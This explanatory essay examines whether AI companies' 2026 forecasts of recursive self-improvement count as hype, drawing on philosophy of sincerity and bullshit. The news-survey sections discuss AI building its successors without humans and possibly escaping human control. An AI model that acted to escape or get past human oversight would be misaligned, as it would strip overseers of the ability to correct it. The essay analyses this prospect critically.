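# Honestly held AI forecasts, chosen and stated for effect

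## What AI companies forecast about self-improving AI, and why it is called hype

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which AI systems build better AI systems, which then build even better ones. *RSI Is the New AGI*, a 2026 article from the teaching company DeepLearning.AI, recounts that I. J. Good argued in 1965 that a sufficiently advanced machine could improve its own design and quickly surpass human intelligence. Eliezer Yudkowsky, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, later made the idea a central concern of research on AI risk. It stayed largely theoretical until 2026, when Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, each published figures on how much AI now speeds up their own research, along with claims about where this leads. Critics called the claims hype, roughly meaning talk that raises expectations beyond what the evidence supports.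 Defenders replied that the speakers believe what they say.

In a self-improvement loop, version one of a model produces version two, which is faster and more capable, and version two produces version three. Closing the loop is difficult because building a new model involves many different jobs. Hindustan Times' *Will artificial intelligence soon escape human control?* lists some of them: data scientists work on theory, coders put it into practice, systems engineers scale up the prototype, other people hunt for new training data, and safety teams check the result. AI already does some of this work well. A programmer may soon be able to spend a whole career without typing a line of code, but it could be much longer before an AI system can negotiate for a collection of scientific papers that nobody has yet digitised.

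### A weak sense and a strong one

Companies disagree about how much AI must do for its work to count as recursive self-improvement. Some use the term in a weak sense, for any contribution by AI to building a better model. Others use it in a strong sense, for AI that builds its own successor without humans, as the Associated Press reporters Huamani and Ortutay noted in the Los Angeles Times article *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?*. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, told them that something like the weak version has gone on for years, with engineers using one generation of models to write code for the next. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI claims to have achieved the strong version.

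*When AI builds itself*, Anthropic's best-known text on the subject, uses "recursive self-improvement" (RSI) only in the strong sense, for a system that can design and develop its successor fully autonomously. OpenAI has used the term more loosely. It announced seeing "early signs" of RSI in today's systems, which can only be the weak sense, and in September 2026 it wrote of "aligned, full RSI" as something it does not yet know how to reach safely. Elon Musk, whose company xAI makes the Grok models, said in March that each successive model "is built by the one before it", and then explained that the process was not yet fully automated.

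The word "full" often marks the difference. Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* reported that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in September that recursive self-improvement (RSI) was already starting to happen across the industry, though not in fully autonomous form. By November he was proposing a speed limit to prevent "full RSI", in a passage quoted in mathematician Olle Häggström's *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026). Someone who applied Anthropic's June definition to Amodei's September sentence, and missed his qualification, would conclude that AI had begun to design its successors unaided.

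### What the companies said in 2026

Marina Favaro and Jack Clark published Anthropic's statement on 4 June. They wrote that the company was handing a growing share of AI development to AI, citing internal figures such as the proportion of code that Claude writes. They concluded that full recursive self-improvement was not inevitable but "could come sooner than most institutions are prepared for". They thought the most likely outcome was that AI would automate much of the work while people still set its direction. They also argued that the world should have the option of slowing or pausing AI development, and said they expected Anthropic to do so if its rivals verifiably did the same.

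OpenAI followed on 6 September with *Research acceleration* (2026). The company said it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction. It also said it was making strong progress toward an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

The same month, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly the summer and that companies must improve its capabilities more slowly. In a second part, published on 30 November, he announced that Anthropic would wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve future ones, a delay that could grow over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026).

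### Forecasts, targets and warnings

These announcements contain several kinds of claims about the future, and anyone who later checks whether a speaker was right will need to tell them apart.

A forecast is a claim about what will happen and when, with or without a probability. Suppose the head of a laboratory says, "There is a 30% chance that by the end of 2031 an AI system will train a better successor with no human help." That is a forecast, and so is "It will happen by 2031." A target is something an organisation aims to achieve, such as "We mean to have a system running our overnight experiments by next June." If the system is not ready by then, the laboratory is late, but nobody has made a false prediction. A warning is about something the speaker wants people to avoid, such as "Unless somebody first works out how to inspect these systems, we could lose control of them."

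A median forecast is the date that a forecaster thinks is equally likely to be too early or too late. If the same laboratory head says "my median is 2034", she thinks there is a 50% chance that the event happens by the end of that year. The other 50% covers every later year and the possibility that it never happens. She may well think 2031 is the single most likely year, because a long tail of late dates can make the median later without changing the most likely year. A forecaster who puts the chance of "never" above 50% has no median date.

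Real statements fit these categories fairly well. Clark puts the odds at 60% that AI will be able to build its own successor without human help by the end of 2028, the Hindustan Times reported. This is a forecast with a probability, and because the probability is above half, his median date is no later than the end of 2028. Musk forecast full automation perhaps by the end of 2026 and no later than 2027, but gave no probability. OpenAI's March 2028 date is a target. Clark's statement with Favaro is mostly a warning. It projects the length of tasks that AI will be able to complete if the trend holds, but it gives no date for the strong form of self-improvement. In its illustrated timeline, the stage at which AI closes the loop is dated "20XX?".

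The categories get mixed up when other people retell a claim. Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* (2026) opened with the claim that AI will soon be able to advance itself without human involvement, and cited the June statement as its source. Favaro and Clark had written "could" and given no date, so the opening turned a possibility into a near-term forecast, though the article later quoted the more careful wording.

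### The dispute over the June statement

Much of the suspicion came from the statement's timing. Anthropic had confidentially filed to sell shares to the public only the week before, and within the past month it had overtaken OpenAI as the most valuable AI laboratory, at $965 billion. Beatrice Nolan, a reporter at *Fortune*, noted both facts in *Anthropic warns AI could soon build itself without human involvement* (2026) and wrote that some observers were asking whether the statement was also a way to stir up hype before the company's stock market debut. She added that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, had earlier accused Anthropic of pursuing "regulatory capture", meaning the use of safety talk to win rules that would slow its rivals. Anthropic rejects the accusation.

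Others doubted that Anthropic wanted a slowdown at all. Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, told Scientific American that he did not think the call was genuine and that he thought Amodei wanted to keep going at full speed (*Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced*). Mark Riedl, a professor of computing at the Georgia Institute of Technology, wrote that the big AI companies were all jumping on a "hype train". Anthropic did not answer the magazine's questions about the criticism. Doubters could point to its decision in February to drop a promise never to train a system unless it could guarantee in advance that its safety measures were adequate. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, said then that stopping alone while competitors pressed ahead would help nobody. Favaro and Clark argued similarly in June that a pause by one laboratory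 would mostly change who is in front. This position is at least consistent, but it requires nothing of the company until its rivals agree to stop, which several critics think they never will.

The coincidence with the share sale proves less than it first seems to. Anthropic filed in late May and listed in November, so anything it published in between would have fallen in the run-up to the sale, and its leaders had voiced fears about uncontrolled AI for years before that. The Hindustan Times article acknowledged that it was easy to be cynical, since any market leader would like its competitors to stop trying to catch up, but still judged that the company's leaders "seem sincere". But there was clearly money in self-improving AI. The Japanese company Sakana AI launched a laboratory for it, and the analyst Michael Spencer remarked that the latest batch of very large early funding rounds had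 gone to start-ups with this focus.

A call for restraint does not necessarily hurt a company's share price. Anthropic's shares rose 5% on the day Amodei published his second essay, which also disclosed that the company had put off pretraining its next model until January, according to the Greek newspaper Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος (2026), in *Anthropic*. One day's movement after a volatile first week of trading cannot show that investors reward warnings, but it weakens the argument that the warnings must be sincere because they are bad for business.

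Other sceptics questioned the timing of self-improvement rather than anyone's motives. Arun Rao, who teaches at UCLA, expected it to take longer than Anthropic did. The AI policy researcher Miles Brundage said he was less persuaded about recursive self-improvement than some of his peers, and Matthew Barnett, a co-founder of Mechanize, pointed to shortages of data and computing power. *RSI Is the New AGI*, which gathers these reactions, stresses that programs that carry out an engineer's requests are far from a system that directs the whole research effort. Giansiracusa similarly argued that more AI-written code suggests a helpful technology rather than "a great leap". METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, has since found that Anthropic's models improved on certain tasks about twice as fast in 2026 as in earlier years, according to Marketplace's *What happens if AI becomes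 its own successor?* (2026). This supports the claim that progress has sped up. It leaves open whether AI can take over the choice of what to research, which is the main basis for doubts about self-improvement in the strong sense.

Some readers took the statement as important news. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* called it a significant report and arguably the most important development in a crowded month for the company. Clark was open about wanting publicity. He told Axios that the best course had always been to "socialize the concept" and give people a sense of what was coming, and that he wanted lawmakers to be familiar with it early. He said the purpose was to prepare the public, while critics suspected that the share sale was the reason.

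The sharpest attack came from Cal Newport, a computer scientist and writer who calls this style of publicity "doom trolling". His *Dear AI Companies* compares the June statement to a car maker announcing that its trucks might start bursting into flames. He made the full case in a *New York Times* opinion piece, which the West Coast Stat Views blog post *Newport is also the guy who suggested that Anthropic deserved the Nobel* (2026) quotes at length. He correctly observed that the statement did not propose a pause and said only that one would be good if it were possible. "There are really only two options", he wrote, for what AI companies intend, and he found both monstrous. Either they believe that their systems could cause catastrophe, in which case they must stop building them at once and lobby for others to stop, or they are not really worried and spread alarm for other ends, such as making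 their technology look more powerful before a share sale or attracting engineers.

In a post on X that *RSI Is the New AGI* quotes, Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton School, found a little navel-gazing in the same statement, some marketing, and "a lot of very sincere beliefs" about what the company expects to happen. If a statement can be both sincere and marketing, proof that Clark and Favaro meant every word would not show that it wasn't hype, and proof that it helped to sell shares would not show that they doubted it. Newport's argument depends on sincerity and hype being mutually exclusive.

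## Why a forecast can be both sincere and promotional

Much of the quarrel over hype is based on a simpler version of Newport's either-or. On this view, a forecast isn't hype if the speaker believes it, and if she doesn't, it is only marketing and the audience can dismiss it. Anyone who accepts this argument only has to find out whether the speaker believes the forecast. Defenders of the AI companies therefore point out how long the companies' leaders have held these views, and critics look for signs that the leaders don't really hold them.

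Belief comes in degrees, so it isn't always clear whether a speaker believes a claim. If Clark had left out his 60% and said flatly that AI will build its own successor by the end of 2028, he would have been making a claim he thought 60% likely to be true, and it is hard to say whether that counts as believing it. The word "could", by contrast, is easy to use honestly at very different levels of confidence. In *Machines of Loving Grace*, his October 2024 essay on the benefits of AI, Amodei wrote that powerful AI "could come as early as 2026" and that it could also take much longer. Someone could honestly write that whether they put the chance of 2026 at 5% or 50%.

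The question of whether a forecaster believes a forecast has to be about the claim as worded, including any probability attached to it. That question usually has an answer, but the answer doesn't settle whether the forecast is promotional, because a forecaster can believe a claim and also state it for effect.

### Sincerity and accuracy

In *Truth and Truthfulness*, the British philosopher Bernard Williams (2002) wrote about the "virtues of truth", the qualities people show in wanting to know the truth, finding it out and telling it to others. He named two, accuracy and sincerity, which people often confuse when they talk about honesty. Colin McGinn, reviewing the book for The New York Review of Books, explains accuracy as taking care in forming beliefs: getting the best evidence within reason, weighing it impartially and guarding against wishful thinking. Sincerity means saying what one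 believes and avoiding deception.

McGinn gives the example of a cigarette company executive. He may know exactly how harmful cigarettes are but be unwilling to say so, in which case his beliefs are accurate but he is not sincere. Or he may sincerely believe that cigarettes are harmless because he has wishfully ignored the best evidence. An AI executive could deceive himself in the same way. His fortune and ten years of his work look better if his machines are about to improve themselves, which gives him a motive to stop looking for objections. His forecast would be sincere, but it would also be hype, because it would lead people to expect more than the evidence supports.

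Even a sincere and careful speaker can leave a listener with a false belief. Williams imagined a primitive society whose members warn each other of approaching bears. A reviewer of *Truth and Truthfulness* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews supposes that each "bear" is really an enemy in a convincing bear suit. The person who shouts "bear" has looked as carefully as anyone could and says what he thinks, but he is wrong. The reviewer also notes Williams's remark that anyone who relies on what a speaker said relies on more than what he said. When a chief executive names a year, listeners will probably assume that it is her best estimate, even if she never said so.

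It is also a mistake to dismiss a forecast just because the person stating it doesn't believe it. Suppose a laboratory's press officer thinks progress will stall next year, but her job is to read out a forecast from a team that has tracked progress carefully for five years. She is insincere, but the forecast is well supported. Her word alone isn't enough reason to accept it, but her doubts don't change the team's data, so a journalist who dismissed the forecast because of them would be ignoring good evidence.

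### Three questions instead of one

Readers can judge a forecast better by asking three questions: whether the speaker believes the claim as worded, why the speaker made it now and in this form, and whether it leaves the audience with an accurate view. "Accurate" here has to mean consistent with the evidence available at the time, because nobody can yet check a forecast about 2028.

The answer to one of these questions doesn't determine the answer to another, though the answers may tend to go together. For example, a speaker who picks claims for their effect has more reason to leave out the qualifications, and her audience is then more likely to reach a wrong conclusion. The table simplifies the question about reasons to whether the speaker chose the claim for its effect on the audience. All the examples are invented.

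| Believed? | Chosen for effect? | Audience's view accurate? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Before a vote on AI safety rules, a chief executive publishes her odds of automated research, with the reasons for doubt. Legislators come away with a fair picture. |
| Yes | Yes | No | A chief executive tells investors the earliest date he thinks possible. They take it for his best estimate. |
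| Yes | No | Yes | A colleague asks an engineer what she expects, and she gives her median date and explains how unsure she is. |
| Yes | No | No | A researcher answers a student's question with a forecast that rests on an error in her chart. The student believes it. |
| No | Yes | Yes | A recruiter who privately expects a slowdown quotes a well-supported forecast to attract applicants. They form sound expectations. |
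| No | Yes | No | A founder promises an automated laboratory by spring to close a funding round, knowing that nobody has started work on it. |
| No | No | Yes | A press officer reads out the official forecast, which she doubts, because reading it out is her job. It is well supported. |
| No | No | No | An employee repeats from habit an office forecast that he has stopped believing. A new colleague trusts it, though the evidence has turned against it. |

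Proof that a speaker is sincere rules out only the bottom half of the table, which leaves both the chief executive who informs the legislators and the one who misleads his investors.

### What counts as hype

The philosopher Kristen Intemann argues in *Understanding the Problem of "Hype"* (2022) that people can mislead an audience without intending to and without saying anything strictly false. For that reason, and because existing rules already forbid scientific fraud, she rejects some scholars' proposal to define hype as a kind of fraud. Treating "sincere" and "promotional" as mutually exclusive would make more sense under that definition, because a fraudster knows that what he says is false.

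One of Intemann's cases is a 2016 *Washington Post* story about stem cell treatment for stroke patients. The researchers had designed the eighteen-patient trial to test whether the treatment was safe, so it could not show whether the treatment worked. The article said so, and the lead researcher warned against overselling the results. But he also told the paper about a 71-year-old wheelchair user who was walking again, and the headline called the researchers "stunned". Six of the patients had serious adverse effects. Intemann thinks the coverage would lead readers, especially those who did not know how clinical trials work, to overrate the evidence that the treatment was safe and effective.

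By Intemann's definition, hype exaggerates the benefits of science or technology, or the evidence for those benefits, in a way that hides risks or invites conclusions that the evidence doesn't warrant. Leaving something out can also exaggerate. For example, many journalists wrote about star athletes who had injections of platelet-rich plasma for their injuries. Most never claimed that science supported the treatment, but they also didn't mention that trials had failed to produce evidence for it. Because Intemann judges a statement by what it invites people to conclude, a forecast can be hype even if a wary audience isn't misled by it. She thinks such a forecast can still damage trust in scientists.

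Savannah Thais, of Columbia University, defines AI hype by the evidence for a claim rather than by its audience. In *Misrepresented Technological Solutions in Imagined Futures* (2024), she defines it as any claim about a system's performance or capabilities that lacks empirical or rigorous theoretical support. Empirical support means reproducible research whose results hold outside the original experiment, and the claim must describe those results precisely. For example, a high score on a multiple-choice test does not justify saying that a model understands language. Theoretical support means a proof from statistical or mathematical theory.

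By that standard Clark's 60% forecast is hype, and so is any other dated forecast of self-improving AI, however modest. No experiment has shown an AI system building its successor unaided, and no theorem proves that one will. Intemann would first ask what Clark's listeners are likely to conclude. She accepts that communicating science always involves going somewhat beyond the evidence, since investors and policymakers need to know what may be coming.

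A publication can also meet Intemann's definition but not Thais's. Suppose a laboratory publishes a careful, reproducible result about coding tasks and leaves out that its system is bad at deciding which experiments to run. Thais's definition does not apply, because every claim the laboratory makes has support. Intemann's does apply if readers are likely to conclude that automated research is close. Thais's test is easier to use because a critic needs only the claim and the studies behind it. But nearly every forecast fails that test, so it cannot separate careful forecasts from reckless ones, and Intemann's is better for that purpose.

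Applying Intemann's definition requires value judgments, because how much evidence is enough depends partly on how bad it would be to be wrong. In 1998 the biologist Patricia Hunt discovered by accident that BPA, a chemical leaching from plastic cages and water bottles, was damaging the eggs of her mice. She warned the public on limited evidence because manufacturers used BPA in baby bottles and she preferred the risk of being alarmist to the risk of widespread harm. Industry representatives called her an alarmist. Intemann uses "alarmism" for exaggeration in the pessimistic direction and thinks Hunt may not have been guilty of it, given what was at stake. An exaggeration about self-improving AI can be both hype and alarmism, because a reader who expects the technology sooner than the evidence suggests will overrate both its benefits and its dangers.

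Neither Intemann nor Thais makes the speaker's belief part of the definition.

### Two choices that Amodei explained

Speakers rarely explain why they publicise one belief and keep quiet about another. Amodei has done it at least twice.

In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Dario Amodei wrote that most people underestimate how good AI could be, and gave four reasons why he and Anthropic had said little about it. First, market forces would bring many of the benefits anyway, whereas people's actions could greatly change the risks, so he had more leverage by talking about risks. Second, AI companies that dwell on AI's benefits can come across as propagandists, and he thought it "bad for your soul" to spend too much time "talking your book", a trader's phrase for promoting what you already own. Third, he disliked hearing leaders talk like prophets. Fourth, he thought that a science-fiction tone, with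 talk of uploaded minds and space exploration, made people take the subject less seriously.

None of these reasons involves doubt about the benefits. By his own account, Amodei believed in them but mostly kept quiet, largely because of how people would react. He then published the essay because he wanted a different reaction. He wrote that fear was not enough to motivate people and that they needed hope and something to rally around. He also explained that he had put things strongly because a concrete vision does more to advance discussion than a heavily hedged one. He said that he meant his predictions "earnestly and sincerely", and he may well have believed the same things before he wrote the essay as after.

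In 2025 he became much more outspoken. He predicted that AI could soon eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs, and in the *New York Times* he attacked a proposed ten-year moratorium on AI regulation. When Big Technology (2025) asked him why, he described himself as one of the most bullish people about how fast AI would improve. He said that as powerful systems came closer, he had wanted to say such things "more forcefully, more publicly, to make the point clearer".

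This could mean that new evidence had made him more confident, or that he was no more confident than before but thought the matter had become more urgent. He would be honest in either case, but listeners would have a reason to raise their own estimates only if he had become more confident.

Amodei also had a commercial reason to speak up. Anthropic's annualised revenue had grown from $1.4 billion in March to nearly $4.5 billion in July, and most of it came from companies that built its models into their products. These customers are more likely to commit to a supplier whose models they expect to keep improving. He himself talked about his father, who died of a rare illness in 2006, a few years before a breakthrough made it 95% curable. He said it made him angry when people called him a doomer who wanted to slow things down. Both motives may have influenced him, and an interview can't show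 how much each one mattered.

Emilio Barkett, also of Columbia, reads the 2024 essay more harshly in *The Compulsory Imaginary* (2026). He compares it with *The Intelligence Age*, which OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman published a few weeks earlier, and finds what he calls a "self-exemption move" in both. Amodei criticises leaders who sound like prophets, then foresees cures for most diseases, a doubled human lifespan and a lasting triumph for liberal democracy. In Barkett's view, the criticism makes Amodei look reasonable and so makes his predictions more credible. He adds that Amodei objected to the tone of science fiction, not its content, and presented equally radical predictions more soberly.

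Barkett rejects the defence that Amodei was only hedging, as careful writers do. He says a real hedge narrows the claims that follow it or opens up alternatives to them, and Amodei's opening does neither. He thinks the position of a leading AI company pushes the people who run it toward such visions, whatever their individual misgivings, and he does not accuse Amodei of bad faith.

Amodei has a reasonable defence. He said the essay described what might happen "if everything goes right", called its contents guesses and set aside the question of when powerful AI would arrive. After the opening, he listed limits on what intelligence can achieve, including slow experiments, missing data and the laws of physics, and he rejected the idea that superhuman AI would transform the world within days. These limits narrow his later claims, so the essay as a whole does better on Barkett's test than its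 opening does. Barkett grants that the list is a genuine attempt at analysis but thinks it mainly makes the optimistic numbers look calculated.

Amodei also followed the essay with a long one on the dangers of AI. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, found it entirely consistent with Amodei's earlier statements. That is some evidence of sincerity, but Barkett's complaint could be right even if Amodei was completely sincere. Barkett also doesn't show that the essay misled anyone. He analyzes the text of the two essays and says his method cannot establish how readers took them.

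### Strategic amplification

Amodei was describing what can be called strategic amplification, which means choosing which honestly held claims to publicise, and how strongly to state them, for the effect on an audience. A statement has to meet three conditions to count as strategic amplification.

- The speaker believes the claim as worded.
- The speaker had an honest alternative, such as another claim, a more hedged version, a different moment or silence.
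- The reaction that the speaker expected helped to decide between them, over and above the ordinary aim of answering what people had asked.

A rough check on the last condition is to ask whether the speaker would have said the same thing in the same way if she had expected the opposite reaction.

The three conditions don't require a selfish motive or a misled audience. A public health campaign can meet them and leave people better informed. Clark's effort to familiarise lawmakers with self-improving AI also meets them, if he believes what he says. The founder who promises an automated laboratory that nobody has started on does not meet them, because she is lying. Neither does an executive who presents as certain something he privately thinks has a 50% chance of happening.

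Joan Donovan and danah boyd had earlier used the phrase "strategic amplification" in *Stop the Presses?*. They described "strategic silence", in which editors decide, for the public good, not to report some things, for instance about suicides. They argued that news organisations and technology platforms should also practise strategic amplification, by working out responsible ways to decide what to spread. Their advice was for people who control how far other people's words travel. When the term is applied to a speaker choosing which of her own beliefs to state, it only describes the choice, which may be good or bad.

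### Two objections

One objection is that the notion is empty because all speech involves selection, since a speaker can't say everything she believes. Its premise is true. boyd (2018), in *Media Manipulation, Strategic Amplification, and Responsible Journalism*, pointed out that a conference has only so many speaking slots and a newspaper's front page only so much space. Intemann likewise says that emphasising some risks or findings over others is unavoidable and isn't hype in itself.

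But people select in different ways. A weather service leaves out nearly everything its scientists know, and it still gives the chance of rain every morning whether or not anyone will like the number. An engineer answering a colleague's question selects what is relevant to it. Neither chooses based on how people will react, but a company does when it publishes a forecast because its leaders think the moment is right. Outsiders can sometimes see the difference, because a company that commits to a publication schedule in advance has less freedom to choose its timing. Williams discussed a broader version of the objection, that all argument is really just persuasion and manipulation. He traced it to the Greek sophists and accepted that it can make people more realistic, but he objected that it hides real differences, such as the one between hearing an argument and being hit.

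A better objection is that sincerity still matters, because a claim that a well-informed speaker believes is better evidence than one that he doesn't. This is right, and a made-up example shows how much difference it can make. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 20% chance that AI will be running whole research programmes by 2030, which is odds of 1 to 4. She then hears an engineer at a leading laboratory predict that it will. Suppose that an engineer like him would come to believe this 60% of the time if it were true and 30% of the time if it were false. If he only says what he believes, his prediction is twice as likely if it is true as if it is false, so her odds should double to 2 to 4, or about 33%. If he would have made the prediction whatever he believed, it tells her nothing and she should stay at 20%. (The philosopher Harry Frankfurt's word for speech that the truth does not govern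 is "bullshit".)

Now suppose that the engineer is sincere but prone to wishful thinking. He would come to believe the forecast 90% of the time if it were true and 80% of the time if it were false. Hearing him should then raise the reader's confidence in the forecast only from 20% to about 22%. In Williams's terms, he has sincerity but lacks accuracy. The reader learns what he believes, but his belief is weak evidence because he formed it carelessly.

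She also has to judge whether he is sincere, which is harder when the forecast is good for his company. McGinn gives the example of someone who spots an acquaintance's lost $100 bill and says where it is, although he could have lied and kept it. His honesty is easy to see because it cost him $100. An engineer who owns shares in his laboratory gives no such evidence of honesty when he predicts that it will soon automate research, even if he believes it.

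Whether forecasters believe their forecast matters most when listeners have no other way to judge it. The more outsiders can check the internal figures in Anthropic's June statement and judge what follows from them, the less they need to know whether Favaro and Clark believed their conclusion.

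## Frankfurt's account of indifference to truth

Some people would make the same forecast however likely they thought it was to come true. Harry Frankfurt, a moral philosopher at Princeton, wrote the best-known analysis of this way of speaking in a 1986 essay, later published as a short book, *On Bullshit* (Frankfurt, 2005). He acknowledged that people often use "bullshit" as a general term of abuse, but he wanted to know what it means when they use it more precisely, and how bullshit differs from lying.

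### How a bullshitter differs from a liar

A liar has to pay attention to the truth. If the head of a laboratory tells investors that a training run succeeded in May when it failed, she has to think she knows what happened, and she has to fit her story to what else the investors know, such as when the company bought its chips and what its engineers have said in public. Frankfurt describes a liar as placing one falsehood at one point in a system of beliefs, where the truth would otherwise be. In that sense she responds to the truth and even respects it.

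The bullshitter, Frankfurt writes, "does not care whether the things he says describe reality correctly." He picks them out, or makes them up, to suit his purpose. Most people treat a statement's being false as a reason not to make it, though often a weak one, while the rare person who loves deceiving for its own sake treats it as a reason to make it. To the bullshitter it is neither. He pretends to be trying to tell the truth and hides that he has no interest in whether he succeeds.

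Frankfurt illustrates this with a story about Ludwig Wittgenstein. Fania Pascal, who knew him in Cambridge in the 1930s, had just had her tonsils out when he called, and she croaked that she felt like a run-over dog. Wittgenstein was disgusted and told her that she didn't know what a run-over dog feels like. Frankfurt finds this absurdly intolerant, if it happened that way, but he thinks Wittgenstein was objecting that Pascal's description was far more specific than anything she knew, and that she wasn't trying to get it right. She wasn't lying, because she did feel bad, and she hadn't made a careless mistake either.

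A forecaster can do the same with a date. An executive may have a strong sense that AI is improving quickly and say on stage that it will design its own successor in eighteen months. He could be reporting his impression accurately but making up the date. Frankfurt thought people were bound to produce bullshit whenever they had to talk about something they didn't know enough about, as often happens in public life. Interviewers ask the heads of AI companies for dates that nobody knows. An executive can answer honestly by explaining how unsure he is, but giving only a year makes for a better headline.

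### The Fourth of July orator

Frankfurt's most useful example for judging forecasts is a Fourth of July orator who goes on about "our great and blessed country" and its divinely guided Founding Fathers. The orator isn't lying, because he isn't trying to make anyone believe something about American history that he thinks is false. He wants his listeners to see him as a patriot with deep feelings about his country's origins and mission, and he doesn't much care what they think about the Founding Fathers.

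Frankfurt brings up the orator while discussing the philosopher Max Black, who defined "humbug" as a way of misrepresenting one's own thoughts, feelings or attitudes. Frankfurt thought this was close but wrong about bullshit, because a bullshitter necessarily misrepresents only what he is up to. An orator who really is a patriot gives no false impression of his feelings, but by Frankfurt's account he may still be bullshitting.

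Everything a bullshitter says may be true. Frankfurt compares bullshit to a counterfeit, which can be an exact copy of the real thing, so that the only thing wrong with it is how it was made. The bullshitter may even believe every word. Stokke and Fallis (2025), in *Bullshitters and Ordinary Liars*, imagine an orator who tells the story of George Washington chopping down a cherry tree because it will make her look patriotic. Suppose she believes the story. Her statement is then truthful only by accident, because she would have told the story for the same reason even if she had believed it was false.

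The two philosophers turn this into a tentative test. A speaker S is not guided by the truth in making a claim p if both of these hold:

- If S believed that p was true, S would say p for reasons R.
- If S believed that p was false, S would say p for the same reasons R.

The test is whether the speaker's reasons would change if her belief did, and it allows for mixed motives. Stokke and Fallis point out that people rarely say something only because it is true, since they usually also want to persuade, comfort or advise someone.

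Stokke and Fallis apply this idea to two liars. Louise wants to sell Tom an umbrella, so she tells him that it always rains in Chicago at this time of year, though she believes the opposite. Jerry wants to stay at home and watch television, so he turns down a dinner invitation by saying that he is eating with his mother. If Jerry really had been eating with his mother, he would have said so because it was true. Louise would have made her claim about the rain to sell the umbrella, whether or not it was true. Stokke and Fallis therefore suggest that she is bullshitting as well as lying, whereas Jerry is only lying. They concede that a critic could ask why Louise wouldn't also have made her claim because it was true, if she had believed it.

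The same doubt arises about a founder who raises money with a forecast he believes. He is in Louise's position, except that he isn't lying. His belief may have been one of his reasons for making the forecast, or it may have made no difference.

Frankfurt would not have accepted "he really believes it" as a defence. At the end of *On Bullshit*, he describes people who have given up on finding out how things are and try instead to be true to themselves. He thought this was preposterous because facts about ourselves are no easier to know than other facts, and concluded that "sincerity itself is bullshit". A careful forecaster can be sincere and still try to find out how things are, but a chief executive who answers every question about his evidence by describing how strongly he feels is offering sincerity in place of accuracy.

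### Critics who define bullshit differently

The political philosopher G. A. Cohen looked for bullshit in the text instead of the speaker's mind. His *Deeper into Bullshit* is mainly about academic writing that is obscure and that nobody can make clear without changing it beyond recognition. He borrowed a test for it from a colleague, Arthur J. Brown, which is to add a "not" to the sentence and see whether its plausibility changes. If it doesn't, the reader hasn't grasped any claim. An honest person can believe such a sentence and repeat it in good faith. Cohen came to think that he and Frankfurt were describing different kinds of bullshit, so both could be right.

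On Cohen's account, whether a forecast is bullshit doesn't depend on whether the forecaster believes it or why he states it. A clear forecast passes Brown's test, because anyone who finds it plausible that AI will write most software by next year will find the denial implausible. Cohen also counted as bullshit any "irretrievably speculative comment", such as the remark that people spend much more time thinking about sex than they did a century ago. A forecast with a date is speculative too, but people can check it when the date arrives.

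Thomas Carson argued, against Frankfurt, that some bullshitters care a great deal about saying only what is true. *What's Wrong with Bullshit* (Cova, 2024) quotes his example of a politician who is asked by a reporter whether she would nominate Supreme Court judges who support *Roe v. Wade*, the ruling that established a right to abortion. She opposes abortion but doesn't want to lose voters who support the right to it. So she replies that there are many things to consider, that the Court is a venerable institution and that she would choose someone with an outstanding legal mind. She avoids the question, but she is careful not to say anything false on television.

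A forecaster can be evasive in the same way. If someone asks an executive whether AI will design its own successor without human help by 2028, he can reply that his engineers have never been so productive. He may believe this, and it may be true, but it doesn't answer the question.

In 2017 Stokke and Fallis proposed a definition that covers both the orator and Carson's politician. It relies on the question under discussion, which is the question the speakers are trying to settle at that moment. A speaker is bullshitting relative to a question if she offers something as an answer to it without caring about giving either an answer her evidence suggests is true or one it suggests is false. The politician cares whether her sentences are true but not whether they answer the question.

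By this definition, the same forecast can be honest as an answer to one question and bullshit as an answer to another. Suppose an executive says that AI could design its own successor by 2028, the earliest date he takes seriously. If the audience asked how soon this is possible, he has answered them. If they asked when he expects it, and he offers 2028 without caring whether his evidence supports that answer, he is bullshitting, even though he believes what he said.

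Florian Cova thinks the definition is too broad. His example is Bob, who has an illness with good days and bad days and is so tired of questions about his health that he always says "fine" without thinking. Bob isn't concerned about what his evidence suggests, but it seems wrong to call him a bullshitter. Cova also thinks the definition leaves out people who answer the question truthfully and still produce bullshit. For example, a student who spent two months typing survey results into a spreadsheet can write on his CV that he was responsible for "data management, integration and integrity" in a professor's laboratory.

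Cova, like Cohen, defines bullshit by features of the claim. On his definition, a claim is bullshit if it seems to make an interesting contribution to some inquiry but a minimally competent person who looked into it would find it much less interesting. A forecast that someone believes and states for effect is then bullshit if it seems impressive only until people ask what exactly will happen. Unlike Frankfurt, Cova can say this without knowing the forecaster's reasons.

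### Indifference to the claim and indifference to the audience

Much of this disagreement arises because a speaker can be indifferent to whether her claim is true, to whether her audience ends up with an accurate picture, or to both. The Fourth of July orator cares about neither. Carson's politician cares that what she says is true, but she has no wish to give voters an accurate picture of whom she would nominate.

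An executive who engages in strategic amplification usually isn't indifferent to whether her claims are true. She rules out the claims she doesn't believe, then chooses among the rest by the reaction she expects. Frankfurt's bullshitter also picks things out to suit a purpose, but doesn't first check whether they are true. The exception is someone like the cherry-tree orator, who believes her claim but would have made it even if she didn't, and so is both sincere and a bullshitter.

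The more common danger in amplification is that the speaker doesn't care whether her audience is accurately informed. If the executive chooses which of her honest beliefs to state based only on what will bring in applause or investment, her listeners will be well informed only when that happens to suit her.

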